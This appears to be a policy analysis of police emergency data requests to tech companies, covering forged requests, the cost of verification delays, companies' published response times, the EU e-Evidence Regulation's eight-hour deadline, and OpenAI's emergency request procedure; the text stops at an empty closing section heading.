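The best published evidence on *p*, the share of emergency requests that are genuine, comes from Kodex, which told KrebsOnSecurity that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had handled in a year failed a second check. If every failure was a forgery and no forgery passed, *p* was about 70%. But some of the failed requests may have come from real officers who gave incomplete details, and Kodex's growing business with financial firms may attract more thieves than usual. The sample is also small compared with the more than 36,000 emergency requests that Verizon received in the second half of 2023.

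Apple's figures suggest a higher *p*. In the second half of 2025 it refused fewer than 8% of its emergency requests for any reason, so the forgeries it caught must also have been fewer than 8% of requests. Neither company can count the forgeries it failed to detect.

The length of the check matters as much as *p*. If the danger grows steadily with time, the same invented harms give these thresholds:

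| Time the check takes | Harm of delay | Disclose first if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.67 | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 40 | 33% |

A company should almost always verify a request when the check takes two minutes, but if nobody at the police station will answer for two hours, it should disclose even if it thinks the request is slightly more likely to be forged than genuine. Faster verification therefore protects customers as well as people in danger, because companies can check more often without a dangerous delay.

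These thresholds assume that the check catches every impostor. If a call-back catches only half of them, waiting prevents half the harm, and the 15-minute threshold falls from 80% to 67%. A company that calls the number on the form without checking it may be making real victims wait for very little protection.

A reviewer can also update *p* without spending more time, by using the sending account's record. Suppose that 90% of requests are genuine, and that 60% of genuine requests but only 5% of forged ones come from accounts with a long record of valid requests. A request from such an account is 99% likely to be genuine, and one from any other account 79%. If a call-back takes 15 minutes, the reviewer should answer requests from accounts with long records at once and call to verify the rest. This works less well once impostors learn of it, because they will pay more for stolen accounts with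 good records, and more than 5% of forged requests will come from such accounts.

The company can reduce the harm from a forged request by first sending only what police need to start the search. In the example, cutting that harm from 20 to 5 would lower the 15-minute threshold to 50%. How much this helps depends on the data, since a detective and a stalker may both want the same thing, such as an address.

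The same rule can be applied to a request to restrict an AI model, but both harms would be very different.

### Proposals to authenticate requests

In July 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. It would require federal, state and tribal courts to digitally sign orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content, and would fund the technology for state and tribal courts. The bill could help with forgeries like the one that took Kodex offline, if they claim to come from an American court. It would do little about forged emergency requests, because those requests involve no court order. After the Apple and Meta cases, Wyden told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that he was asking companies and federal agencies how often hackers abused emergency requests.

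Extending signatures to emergency requests would mean giving keys to officers at thousands of agencies and cancelling those keys when officers leave. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KrebsOnSecurity that the only way to fix the system would be for the FBI to vouch for all state and local police. He doubted that even this would work, because the FBI would have to confirm in real time that a request came from some tiny police department. In November 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in the FBI's own police portal to send a false alert to thousands of agencies from a real FBI address.

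Other proposals need no new law. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, recommended call-backs and dedicated portals that can detect stolen accounts, according to Android Authority. Miller-Osborn would require a call to the police department's public number for every emergency request.

The main objection to stricter checks is that slower responses will lead to deaths. Someone quoted in Techdirt's *Assholes Are Now Forging ‘Emergency Data Requests’* said that trust and safety teams, which handle abuse and danger on a platform, had "quietly saved lives" many times because they could respond rapidly. That is plausible, and Wyden also said that nobody wants companies to refuse requests in genuine emergencies. But nobody seems to have counted the people saved by fast answers or those harmed by forged requests, so the argument depends on how much delay a check adds.

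Verifying that a request is genuine often need not delay the response. In the case of the missing boy, the employee finished the call to the police department before a reviewer looked at the request. The call took 15 minutes, and the review and copying took another 25. If two employees had done these jobs at the same time, the detective could have had her file at 22:05 instead of 22:20, with the same check. The company would need a second person on duty and would have to hold the finished file until the police department confirmed the request.

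The objection is much stronger when nobody answers the phone. At three in the morning, a small department may have no one at its public number who can vouch for a detective, and a mandatory call-back would make the company wait until someone could. Given the invented harms above, a two-hour wait would be a mistake for any request more than 33% likely to be genuine. A mandatory call-back therefore needs either an exception for unanswered calls or a requirement that police departments have someone available to confirm requests at any hour.

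## How fast companies have answered

A 15-minute call-back matters much more when a company normally answers in half an hour than when it takes two days. Few companies have published how long they take. Microsoft has described its answers after three terrorist attacks, partly in a 2016 speech by Brad Smith covered in Silicon UK's article *Microsoft*. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave the US Senate a general figure in his written answers, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024). Meta publishes a median time for some European orders in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Littlehale's *Written Statement* (2015) gives a police account of answers that came late or never came.

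The table also includes Charter's answer to an impostor, because that is a turnaround time too.

| Company | Event | Request | Start and end of the clock | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Charlie Hebdo attack, January 2015 | Suspects' emails | FBI request arrives; Microsoft sends the emails | 45 minutes | Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Paris attacks, November 2015 | Content about suspects at large, in 14 orders | Start not stated; Microsoft hands over the content | Under 30 minutes on average | Silicon UK |
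| Microsoft | Westminster attack, March 2017 | Email information | Start not stated; Microsoft verifies the order and perhaps delivers the data | Under 30 minutes | Microsoft |
| Snap | Emergencies in general, early 2024 | User data | Start not stated; Snap responds | Most within 30 minutes | Spiegel |
| Snap | Ordinary legal process, early 2024 | User data | Start not stated; Snap responds | Most within two to three weeks | Spiegel |
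| Facebook | EU orders, first half of 2025 | User information | Start not stated; Meta gives effect to the order | Median of 5.2 days | Meta |
| Free VPN operator | Texas school threat, spring 2015 | Connection logs, under a court order | Investigators issue the order; a reply arrives | Two and a half weeks, with no data | Littlehale |
| Social media company | AMBER Alert in Tennessee | User records | Police contact the company; no end | Refused without a warrant | Littlehale |
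| Charter | Forged request in a Florida officer's name | Customer's name and address | Request arrives; Charter sends the data | Within minutes | *Wired* |

### Were Microsoft's answers emergency disclosures?

At 5:42 on the morning after the Charlie Hebdo attack, the FBI asked Microsoft for the emails of suspects who were on the run. Microsoft says it sent the data "in precisely 45 minutes", and that the FBI could then pass it to the French authorities. Microsoft does not say how many accounts the request covered.

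This account calls the FBI's message an "emergency request" and, in the next sentence, a "lawful order". *Microsoft's Top Lawyer Discusses Public Trust In Technology*, CRN's report of Smith telling the story to business partners that July, mentions only the emergency request. The FBI may have declared an emergency first and served an order soon afterwards, or Microsoft may have used "lawful order" loosely for a request that the emergency exception allowed it to answer.

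Microsoft's wording for the later attacks points more clearly to legal process. According to Silicon UK, Smith spoke of 14 "lawful orders" after the November attacks and said Microsoft had determined that each was lawful. After Westminster, Microsoft said its team had checked that a "legal order" was valid, and Smith called proper legal process the key to balancing safety and privacy. So at least two of the three best-known response times probably don't measure emergency disclosures.

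If a judge has signed an order, the company has to check that it is valid but does not have to decide whether someone is in danger. Microsoft's times also exclude the time police spent obtaining the order. They are therefore good evidence of how fast staff can receive and check a request and copy the data, but weaker evidence of how fast staff can decide on an officer's word alone. Because they involve a court order, they are closer to the June 2026 case, in which the US government also issued an order.

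Two details of the later figures are uncertain. Microsoft's 2017 statement attributes the 14 requests to both Paris attacks of 2015, but Smith said in his 2016 speech that all of them came in the days and weeks after the November attacks. The speech is more specific and closer to the events, so it is probably right. In the Westminster case, Smith said that the team "responded in under 30 minutes last week to verify" the order and provided the information, so the half hour may have covered only the verification.

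The November average is also consistent with one slow answer. If Smith meant the arithmetic mean, the 14 answers took less than seven hours in total. If 13 of them took ten minutes each, the last could have taken almost five hours.

### What Snap told the Senate

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Snap for statistics on how long it took to respond to various types of legal process. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, answered that the company responded to most legal process within two to three weeks, and to most requests for voluntary disclosure involving an imminent threat to life or serious physical injury within thirty minutes. He did not provide a table or a count.

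Snap's figure is the most useful in the table for an ordinary emergency. It covers all of the company's emergency requests, and its chief executive had good reason to be careful with what he told Congress. It also reflects the work of staff who handle these requests regularly. Authorities in the European Union alone sent Snap 2,975 emergency requests in 2024, about eight a day, according to Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026).

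Snap's figure of "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and the responses it counts could include refusals or questions about the officer's form. Nobody outside Snap appears to have checked the figure.

Snap's two weeks to answer a warrant is about 670 times as long as its thirty minutes for an emergency request. Warrants usually cover more data, and lawyers may need longer to read them, but neither explains a difference of that size. Most of the two weeks must be spent waiting in a queue. If so, a desk answers emergency requests quickly mainly because they skip the queue, and a company that can copy data quickly will still be slow if nobody gives urgent requests priority.

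### The European figures

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires companies to publish the median time they take to carry out authorities' orders. Meta reported a median of 5.2 days for 1,937 orders to provide information about Facebook users in the first half of 2025. Few of these orders look like emergencies. Authorities labelled 490 of them as financial fraud or scams and only 13 as concerning a missing or kidnapped person. Meta warns that the figure may not represent all the requests it receives, emergency requests in particular. Like Snap's two to three weeks, the 5.2 days are a benchmark for ordinary work at a large company.

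Meta also publishes how long it takes to restrict content, which is closer than disclosing data to what a government would ask of an AI company. Its median time to act on 1,965 orders against allegedly illegal content on Facebook was 16.2 hours, less than a seventh of the time it took to provide information. Snap says it usually acts within 30 minutes when a user reports sexual blackmail. Restricting content is therefore not always slower than disclosing data, at least when the company is restricting a post or an account and already has rules for it.

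For emergencies, the largest regular study is the one by Europol and Eurojust, two EU agencies that support police and prosecutors. Their SIRIUS project helps investigators obtain data from foreign online companies and publishes a report every year. The latest edition appeared in July 2026 and covers 2024. It draws on:

- a survey of 227 police respondents, 197 of them in the EU, between August and November 2025;
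- a survey of judicial authorities between July and October 2025, with 63 responses covering all 27 EU countries and 22 from elsewhere;
- interviews with 12 companies and one industry association;
- the transparency reports of Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo.

Its evidence on speed consists mostly of opinions. In the EU, 72% of police were at least satisfied with their department's dealings with foreign companies. That is encouraging but is weak evidence about emergencies, because only 3% said emergency requests were the type they used most. Police also still named long response times as one of the main problems.

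Among the EU judicial respondents, 14% named late answers in emergencies as one of their three main difficulties with direct requests to companies. Many more (46%) named difficulty in working out how and where to send a request. The 14% may understate the problem, because only 13% counted emergency requests among the methods they mainly used, and most of the others may have had little occasion to notice a late answer. If all 63 answered, 14% is about nine people and 13% is about eight, and the sample is too small to tell how far these groups overlap.

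The counts are much larger than the surveys but harder to interpret. EU authorities sent 28,608 emergency requests to the companies in the sample in 2024, up 32% in a year. France sent 19,186 of them, about 55% of all its requests, and Germany sent 4,595, about 3% of its requests. Emergencies are very unlikely to be that much more common in France, so the two countries must use the emergency route very differently. Two companies whose staff work at the same speed could therefore report different emergency response times if one answers mostly French requests and the other mostly German ones.

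The sampled companies provided data for 76% of all EU requests, the highest rate since the series began. This figure covers routine requests too, and each company defines success differently.

In the interviews, companies attributed delays to broad requests, weak justifications, wrong information, identifiers that could match more than one user, extra vetting of unfamiliar authorities, and users who lived outside the requesting country's jurisdiction. An officer can avoid several of these problems before sending the form. One respondent said that in life-threatening cases the project's guidelines let police write to a company directly, without first searching for its contact details. This saves time before the company receives the request.

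### Answers that came too late

A late answer is sometimes useless because a company with short retention periods has deleted the data while the request waited. Data can also be lost before a request arrives. Of the EU judicial respondents who had requested data from foreign companies in 2024, about 72% had found at least once that the data no longer existed when they asked for it, and a third of those affected said this significantly affected their case. Faster responses would not have prevented these losses.

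According to Littlehale, a phone company mishandled a request to preserve data during the search for an abducted baby in Nashville, Tennessee, and lost a voicemail that might have helped convict the kidnapper. He also said that some providers returned search warrants unanswered because they objected to the wording. The officer must then correct the warrant and wait again, but the company could record two prompt answers.

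When Littlehale asked other agencies about such obstacles, more often than not they replied along the lines of "oh, you mean beyond the usual?"

### Which times become public

Companies choose which response times to publicize. A company that answered requests about one attack in 25 minutes and about another in nine hours would be more likely to mention the first in a speech. Microsoft's 14 orders are therefore better evidence than a single case. Although Smith could choose which event to cite, he gave an average for all the orders connected with it, so he could not leave out the slow responses.

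Famous attacks also get unusual treatment. When the FBI called about the Charlie Hebdo suspects, Microsoft's staff would have known about the attack from the news, and the company deals with the FBI often. But a reviewer who receives a request from the detective looking for the missing boy must learn about her case from a form and verify a police department he may never have dealt with.

Response-time figures usually leave out failed requests. The company that refused records in the AMBER Alert case had no turnaround time to report because it never provided the data voluntarily. Meta publishes the number of emergency requests, the number of accounts they concern, and the percentage of requests for which it produced some data. These figures show how many requests failed, but not how long police waited for an answer.

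A company's choice of when to start and stop timing can make its answers look faster. Microsoft counted its 45 minutes from the arrival of the FBI's request, at 14:42 Paris time on the day after the attack. That figure leaves out the time French investigators had already spent learning that the suspects used Microsoft accounts and going through the FBI. When a user's notice lists several pieces of illegal content, Meta stops timing at its first action. In its own example, Meta deals with one item within 24 hours and the other within seven days, and counts the notice as taking 24 hours.

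Police witnesses have the opposite bias, because they testify to Congress about what went wrong. Littlehale wanted a law that would force companies to answer faster, and examples of prompt answers would not have helped his case.

These biases probably do not distort the typical time very much. Snap's figure for all its emergencies is about the same as Microsoft's for famous attacks, and Charter's staff needed only minutes for an obscure case. But all three companies have established procedures, and we know much less about their slowest answers than about their usual ones.

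### A 30-minute median with a 24-hour tail

Suppose that a response desk provides data for 100 emergency requests in a month, with these invented turnaround times:

| Turnaround time | Requests | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 15 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 | 20 hours |
| 3 hours | 10 | 30 hours |
| 8 hours | 6 | 48 hours |
| 24 hours | 4 | 96 hours |

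The median response time for the 100 requests is 30 minutes, so the company could truthfully tell a senator that it answers most emergency requests within half an hour. But the mean is about two hours and ten minutes, because the ten slowest requests account for two-thirds of the 216.5 hours of total response time.

Those ten requests are no less urgent. One may have arrived at three in the morning from a small police department where nobody answered the phone to confirm it. Another may have arrived just after four others, or listed a phone number that matched two accounts.

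To see what the tail costs, take the earlier assumption that the missing boy's risk of dying rises by half a percentage point every 15 minutes, or two points an hour. If all 100 cases were like his, the waiting would cost about 4.3 lives, 2.9 of them in the ten slowest cases. The company could now improve its service in two ways:

- **Speed up the fast answers.** It halves the time for the 60 fastest requests. The median falls to 15 minutes, and the change saves 11 hours of waiting, or about 0.2 lives.
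- **Shorten the worst delays.** It makes sure that no request takes longer than eight hours. The median stays at 30 minutes, but the change saves 64 hours, or about 1.3 lives.

The second change saves almost six times as many lives, but the median doesn't show any improvement. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report medians, so its figures can miss changes like this. Platforms such as Automattic report their medians in hours, which is precise but still leaves out the slowest answers. A more useful figure would be the time within which the company answered 95% of its requests, which is eight hours for the invented desk.

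Slow answers matter even more when police need data from several companies. Suppose the detective sends requests to four companies at once, each with the turnaround times in the table, and their delays are independent. The chance that all four answer within 30 minutes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. The chance that at least one takes eight hours or more is 34%. In Nashville, Littlehale's unit worked through leads on hundreds of phone numbers, accounts and devices in four days, so some slow answers were almost inevitable.

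Counting requests that produced no data also changes the median. Apple provided data for 79% of its emergency requests in the second half of 2025. At about that rate, the invented desk would have received 125 requests to produce its 100 disclosures. If we count the other 25 as never answered, the median for all requests rises from 30 minutes to an hour. This is harsh on the company, which may have had no matching data or may have been right to refuse. But police planning a search need to know how likely they are to have the data within an hour, and they cannot work that out from a median for successful requests alone.

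### What police can reasonably expect

At a large company with a well-staffed desk, police can expect an answer within 30 to 60 minutes after their request arrives, if the staff accept that there is an emergency. Snap's general figure and Microsoft's cases both support this range. The evidence doesn't show how long the slowest answers take, and it would not be surprising if one request in ten took several hours. Police also need time to prepare the request, which took the detective 40 minutes.

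Small firms' response times vary so widely that a typical time would be misleading. A small provider can copy a connection log as quickly as Microsoft can, so the police might have the data within an hour if an employee with the right access answers the phone. If nobody answers, they will probably wait until the next working day. The VPN operator in the Texas case, which blamed its limited resources for the missing logs, took two and a half weeks even with a court order, but this is only one case, and the police had not asked for an emergency disclosure.

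The speed of a cross-border request depends mostly on its route. Police who can write directly to a large foreign company should wait about as long as domestic police do, plus any time the company needs to vet an unfamiliar agency. Going through another country's police takes longer. In the Charlie Hebdo case, one of the most urgent investigations in the world, the FBI had the emails by about 15:30 Paris time on the day after the attack, so the whole process took at most a day and a half.

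Formal legal assistance between governments is slower still. In the survey by Europol and Eurojust, 73% of EU judicial respondents said the length of the process was one of their main problems with countries outside the EU, and 38% named late answers in urgent cases. Even a direct order can take days in routine cases, as Facebook's median shows. New EU rules give companies eight hours to respond in an emergency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The hypothetical desk, with a median response time of 30 minutes, would miss that deadline in 4% of cases.

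## Laws that set a deadline in hours

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, gives a company eight hours to comply with a European Production Order in an emergency and ten days in normal cases. It created these orders for criminal cases in which the authority is in one EU country and the company's representative is in another. Since 18 August 2026, companies have had to obey them unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, whereas in the United States a company may refuse an emergency disclosure request. Every EU country except Denmark takes part.

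### Who judges the emergency

Suppose the detective looking for the missing boy works in an EU country, and the messaging company receives its European orders in Dublin. If she wants the stranger's account details and IP address only to identify him, a prosecutor or a judge can order the company to produce them. Only a judge can order it to produce his messages or a record of who else he has contacted.

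Police can draw up either kind of order themselves if a prosecutor or judge with the right powers then validates it. In an emergency, they can send an order for identifying data before it is validated if they cannot get approval in time and their national law allows the same in a domestic case. They must then seek validation within 48 hours. If they do not get it, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. Even in an emergency, European police need a judge's approval before they can order a company to hand over messages, which American police can request without a judge.

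The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure also counts if disrupting that infrastructure would put people in the same kind of danger. The authority that issues the order decides whether the case qualifies and must give its reasons. The company can reply with its doubts, but it cannot use them to resist enforcement. Littlehale wanted something similar from Congress.

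The company also sees only part of the case. It receives a certificate that gives the reasons for the emergency but leaves out the summary of the case and the argument that the order is necessary and proportionate. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, warn that companies may therefore be unable to spot factual or legal defects in an order. (Richard Salgado is the former Google official who argued against fixed deadlines in 2015.)

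The Regulation does not cover some emergencies. According to its preamble, authorities should issue an order only for a specific offence that has already taken place. A suspected abduction qualifies, and a threat to attack a school is probably an offence in itself. But police looking for a suicidal teenager usually have no offence to investigate, so they still depend on the company to help voluntarily.

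### Eight hours, and the other time limits

Each company covered by the Regulation needs an addressee, an office or legal representative in a participating country that receives orders on the company's behalf. The company and its addressee can both be liable for a failure to comply, so Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), a guide for American companies, warns that the addressee needs real authority and resources and cannot be merely a mailbox.

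The eight hours are one of several limits that apply in an emergency:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Authorities prepare, sign and translate the certificate | None |
| The company delivers the data | 8 hours after it receives the certificate |
| Police seek validation of an order for identifying data that they sent without it | 48 hours |
| An authority in the addressee's country objects, in cases where it must be notified | 96 hours after notification |
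| The issuing authority answers a question about a defective certificate | 5 days |
| An authority in the addressee's country decides whether to enforce an order that the company ignored | 5 working days |

The deadline runs from when the company receives the certificate, so it does not cover the time police spend preparing it. Police may need a judge's approval and also a translation, because the certificate must be in a language that the addressee accepts. If the certificate is incomplete or contains an obvious error, the company has no duty to produce the data until the authority corrects it, so one wrong digit in an account number could extend the wait from eight hours to several days.

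For traffic data and messages, the detective's country must usually notify an authority in the addressee's country, which can object on grounds such as legal privilege, press freedom or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The company ordinarily waits up to ten days for this review, but in an emergency it sends the data first. If the authority later objects, the police must delete the data or limit how they use it, although they may already have read the messages.

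A company does not have to produce data that it lawfully deleted before the order arrived, or data about someone who is not its customer. It can also object that the order would make it break another country's law. It has few other options, and Loksa (2026) notes in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* that companies generally have no independent remedy against the order itself.

EU countries must be able to fine companies up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €100 million for a company with a turnover of €5 billion. Enforcement takes days or weeks, so a fine cannot produce the data in time to help the boy. It can only encourage the company to be ready before the order arrives. Under the Regulation, authorities should pay particular attention to microenterprises that missed an emergency deadline because nobody was working outside business hours, and may decide not to fine them if they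 sent the data without undue delay.

### A deadline that arrived before the system

Many EU countries were not ready when the deadline took effect. In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 22 countries that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive, which requires companies to appoint addressees to receive orders. Most of those countries still had not finished adopting it a week before the Regulation applied, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*. Without a national law and a named addressee, an authority may not know where to send its order.

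Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave companies six months to appoint an addressee, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Some addressees there may therefore not be in place until February 2027. Ireland was better prepared. It had passed its law and set up an Office of Criminal Justice International Cooperation with a director, according to Technology Ireland (2026), a trade association. A minister estimated that more than 600 companies could choose an addressee in Ireland and that orders could reach hundreds of thousands a year, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026). Even 200,000 orders a year would be about 550 a day.

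Authorities and companies are supposed to exchange orders and data through a secure network that links national computer systems. In late June, EuroISPA's *e-Evidence Regulation* (2026) said that this network was still under development and companies would need at least 18 months to build compatible systems after receiving confirmed specifications. Even if the specifications had arrived that day, the systems would not have been ready until about the end of 2027. EuroISPA represents internet providers, who must pay to connect and wanted a grace period, so it had a reason to emphasise the delay. But in August, ComplexDiscovery also described the network as unfinished.

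Until the network is running, authorities can use other fast, secure channels that let the recipient check that an order is genuine. Companies therefore still face the risk of forged requests, and they can now be fined for ignoring a real one. The eight-hour deadline should leave them time to verify an order, since a 15-minute call-back uses only about 3% of it. The finished network should make forgery much harder, because an order that needs a signature will have to carry a qualified electronic signature or seal. This is close to the signed emergency request that nobody has yet built for American police.

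No authority or company appears to have published response times for the first weeks of the new regime, but the Regulation requires EU countries to collect them. For every order that a company fulfils, countries must record the time from issuing the order to obtaining the data, and they must report separate averages for emergencies. Companies may also report their own average time from receiving an order to delivering the data. If a country's average were five hours and the companies' average three, transmission and other delays before the order arrived would account for about two hours.

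These will be the first official figures to cover much of the end-to-end time, though they will omit the time police spend obtaining the order. They will also have some of the same faults as existing figures, since they are averages and leave out orders that failed. The Commission's first yearly report is due by the end of June 2028.

### The conflict with American law

An order for messages may force an American company to choose between two laws. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from giving message contents to foreign governments, even in an emergency. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows an exception for countries that make an agreement with the United States. The EU began talks on an agreement in 2019 and resumed them in 2023, but had not reached one by August 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the United States preferred a framework completed by deals with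 individual EU countries, while the EU wanted a single agreement for the whole Union.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a company that believes American law forbids disclosure can file a reasoned objection within ten days. If the authority insists on the order, a court in the authority's country weighs the interests on both sides, and the company does not have to produce the data in the meantime. The court can uphold the order even if it finds that American law forbids disclosure. This procedure would be far too slow in the case of the missing boy.

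The conflict is less serious for customer records, which police usually need first. American law lets companies give these records to foreign authorities, so the detective can get the stranger's IP address from an American company within the eight hours. To get his messages, she would do better to ask an American agency to use the emergency exception, as French investigators did through the FBI after the Charlie Hebdo attack.

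### Does an AI chat service have to answer?

The Regulation covers communications services such as email and messaging, and other online services that let users communicate with each other. It also covers services that store or otherwise process data on users' behalf, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. The preamble excludes services whose users communicate only with the provider, and cites online legal and accounting advice as examples of services where storage is not essential.

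An AI chatbot that answers a question and keeps no history is probably outside these rules, because its users communicate only with the provider's system and don't come to it for storage. A general assistant is harder to classify. If it keeps years of conversations, holds uploaded files and lets colleagues work in a shared chat, it looks much more like a cloud storage or messaging service. The company could reply that these features are extras and people mainly pay for the answers. I think that argument is weak for a product with shared chats, because letting users communicate with each other is enough by itself to bring a service under the rules. It is stronger for a product with only a saved history, and a court would have to decide how essential the history is.

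Salgado and colleagues point out that nobody tells a company in advance that the Regulation covers it, so an AI company may not learn that an authority considers it covered until an order arrives. If the order concerns an emergency, the company has eight hours to decide whether the law applies to it. However, the Regulation does not require the company to keep data for the police, so a service that stores no conversations would have none to produce.

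### International contact points and the British procedure

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, also requires each member to keep a contact point, staffed by police and justice officials, open day and night to help other members. These contact points can give technical advice and help preserve data before a company deletes it, but countries have usually needed to make a formal request for legal assistance to obtain the data.

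The Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, would shorten this route. In an emergency, defined as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, one country's contact point could ask another's to obtain data from a company without a formal request. The detective's contact point would call the American one, which would approach the company under American law. The Protocol also requires members to have staff available at any hour for emergency legal assistance, but neither procedure has a time limit in hours. The Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

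In the United Kingdom, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, independent officials normally approve police requests for communications data, which excludes the content of messages. In urgent cases a senior police officer can give approval that lasts three days. That officer should not be working on the investigation, though the Act allows exceptions when there is an imminent threat to life. The company must then do what is reasonably practicable to comply, and the government can seek an injunction if it refuses. For content, a minister can issue an urgent warrant that a judicial commissioner reviews within three working days. British authorities can therefore obtain content before a judge has looked at the case, which the e-Evidence Regulation does not allow.

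Unlike the EU, Britain has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, in force since October 2022. British judges can order American companies directly to produce content, although the orders may not target people in the United States. The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019 normally gives a company seven days to comply, and a judge can set a shorter time.

British authorities still rely heavily on the voluntary route, and Apple rarely refuses them. A legal duty would therefore change very few of Apple's decisions, though it might change how long some take.

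### One hour to remove terrorist content

The EU sets a much shorter deadline for restricting material. Under Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, a company that hosts content for the public must remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order.

Each country chooses the authority that issues the order, and it can choose a police agency instead of a court. The order gives the exact web address of the content and explains why it counts as terrorist content. The company must report when it removed the material, so there should be a record of how long it took to comply with each order. If the order contains an obvious error or too little information, the one-hour deadline does not start until the authority has corrected it.

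A company that has never received a removal order from a particular authority gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedures and deadlines, except in a justified emergency. A first removal can therefore take 13 hours from the notice and still be on time. The notice partly substitutes for a standing channel, because it gives a small company time to find out who is contacting it and to have someone on duty when the order arrives.

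An authority in the company's home country can review an order from abroad within 72 hours. The company or the user who posted the content can request a review within 48 hours. If the authority finds that the order seriously or manifestly breaches the rules or fundamental rights, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the content. Companies that systematically or persistently miss the one-hour limit face fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

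In its February 2024 implementation report, the European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, or about 19 a month for the whole EU. They came from authorities in six countries. Authorities can still ask companies to remove content voluntarily, which may be one reason for the low number. According to the Commission, most orders led to swift removal.

This is good evidence that companies can restrict a single item very quickly. The deadline may have helped, since Facebook's median for ordinary orders against illegal content was 16.2 hours, but the comparison is rough because the companies and the content differ. The Commission also had no similar orders without a deadline for comparison. Much of the work happens before the hour begins, when the authority locates the content, classifies it and writes out the reasons.

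### What a deadline changes, and what it costs

A time limit helps most when a company would otherwise answer very late, as the VPN operator did in Littlehale's Texas case, or refuse, as the social media company did in his AMBER Alert case. An eight-hour limit would make little difference to Snap, which says it answers most emergency requests within 30 minutes. The ordinary ten-day limit is also longer than Facebook's median response time of 5.2 days.

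A deadline could even make good companies slower if their staff start to treat it as the target. In the earlier example of 100 emergency requests, a strict eight-hour limit saved 64 hours of waiting by shortening the four slowest answers. If staff took just over an hour longer on each of the 60 fastest answers, they would cancel that gain while still meeting every deadline. The Regulation guards against this by requiring companies to answer "without undue delay" and treating eight hours as the maximum, but an unnecessary delay of two hours is much harder to prove than a missed deadline.

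There is no evidence yet that companies have slowed down. Large firms already handle emergencies in a separate queue, and they have little to gain from making police wait. Deadlines therefore seem more likely to reduce the number of very late answers than to shorten the typical response time.

A shorter limit costs a small company more to meet. With an eight-hour limit, one employee can check the mailbox at 11 p.m. and again at 6 a.m., and still have about an hour to copy the data if an order arrived just after the first check. With a one-hour limit, the company needs an alarm and somebody on call to answer it every night of the year, even though an order may never come. If being on call costs €50 a night, that is €18,250 a year. A large platform could easily afford this, but a forum run by two people might have to close or pay an outside firm.

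Short deadlines also make users' rights harder to protect, because companies risk much less by obeying a bad order than by refusing a good one. The e-Evidence Regulation protects companies from liability for complying in good faith, and an hour gives a lawyer little time to object. Both EU laws try to compensate by allowing a review afterwards. This works better for wrongly removed posts, which a company can put back online, than for private messages that police have already read.

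In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a national law that gave companies one hour to remove terrorist content. Under that law, officials alone decided what was illegal, and a company could not get a court ruling before it had to comply or risk criminal penalties. In August 2022 the Council accepted a law that applied the EU's one-hour rule in France and let companies and users obtain a judge's decision within days.

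## Emergency channels at AI developers

The EU's eight-hour deadline may not apply to AI chatbots, and American law sets no deadline for any company. Police who urgently need data from an AI developer therefore depend mostly on the channel the developer has chosen to set up. These channels are new and receive few requests. Developers also warn police about dangerous users on their own initiative, and OpenAI now appears to send far more referrals than it receives emergency requests.

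### What OpenAI requires

Suppose the missing boy had asked ChatGPT for advice about meeting the stranger, and his parents cannot get into his account. The detective would have to request his data through the Kodex portal, which OpenAI (2026) has required for all government requests for user data since 1 January. She can start at once if Kodex has already verified her, but otherwise registering may take half an hour. OpenAI lists no emergency phone number or other route, so another outage like the one in October 2025 could leave her for hours with no official way to request the data.

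Her request must contain six things:

| OpenAI's requirement | What the detective could write |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the official | Her own, with a direct phone number |
| The circumstances and nature of the emergency | A fourteen-year-old is missing after a stranger offered him a lift |
| Why there is too little time for legal process | He may be in the stranger's car now, and a warrant would take hours |
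| The categories of records wanted | His chats and recent IP addresses |
| How the data is necessary to avert the emergency | The chats may show where he planned to meet the stranger |
| The period covered | The past seven days |

The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet, because the officer has to explain why the chats are necessary before she knows what is in them. Under the emergency exception, the only test is whether the emergency requires disclosure without delay. Apple, Google, Meta and Snap require the danger to be "imminent", but OpenAI does not. OpenAI's list also leaves out an account identifier, which the company requires with legal process and its staff would surely need here, so an officer who follows the list exactly may get a question back instead of the data.

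OpenAI evaluates each emergency request case by case and promises no response time. It was already evaluating requests this way in July 2024 (OpenAI, 2024).

European users have a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which normally requires police outside Ireland to go through government channels. In an emergency, the company may disclose data to them directly. The company's policy does not mention European Production Orders, which became available eight months after the policy took effect.

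### What other developers offer

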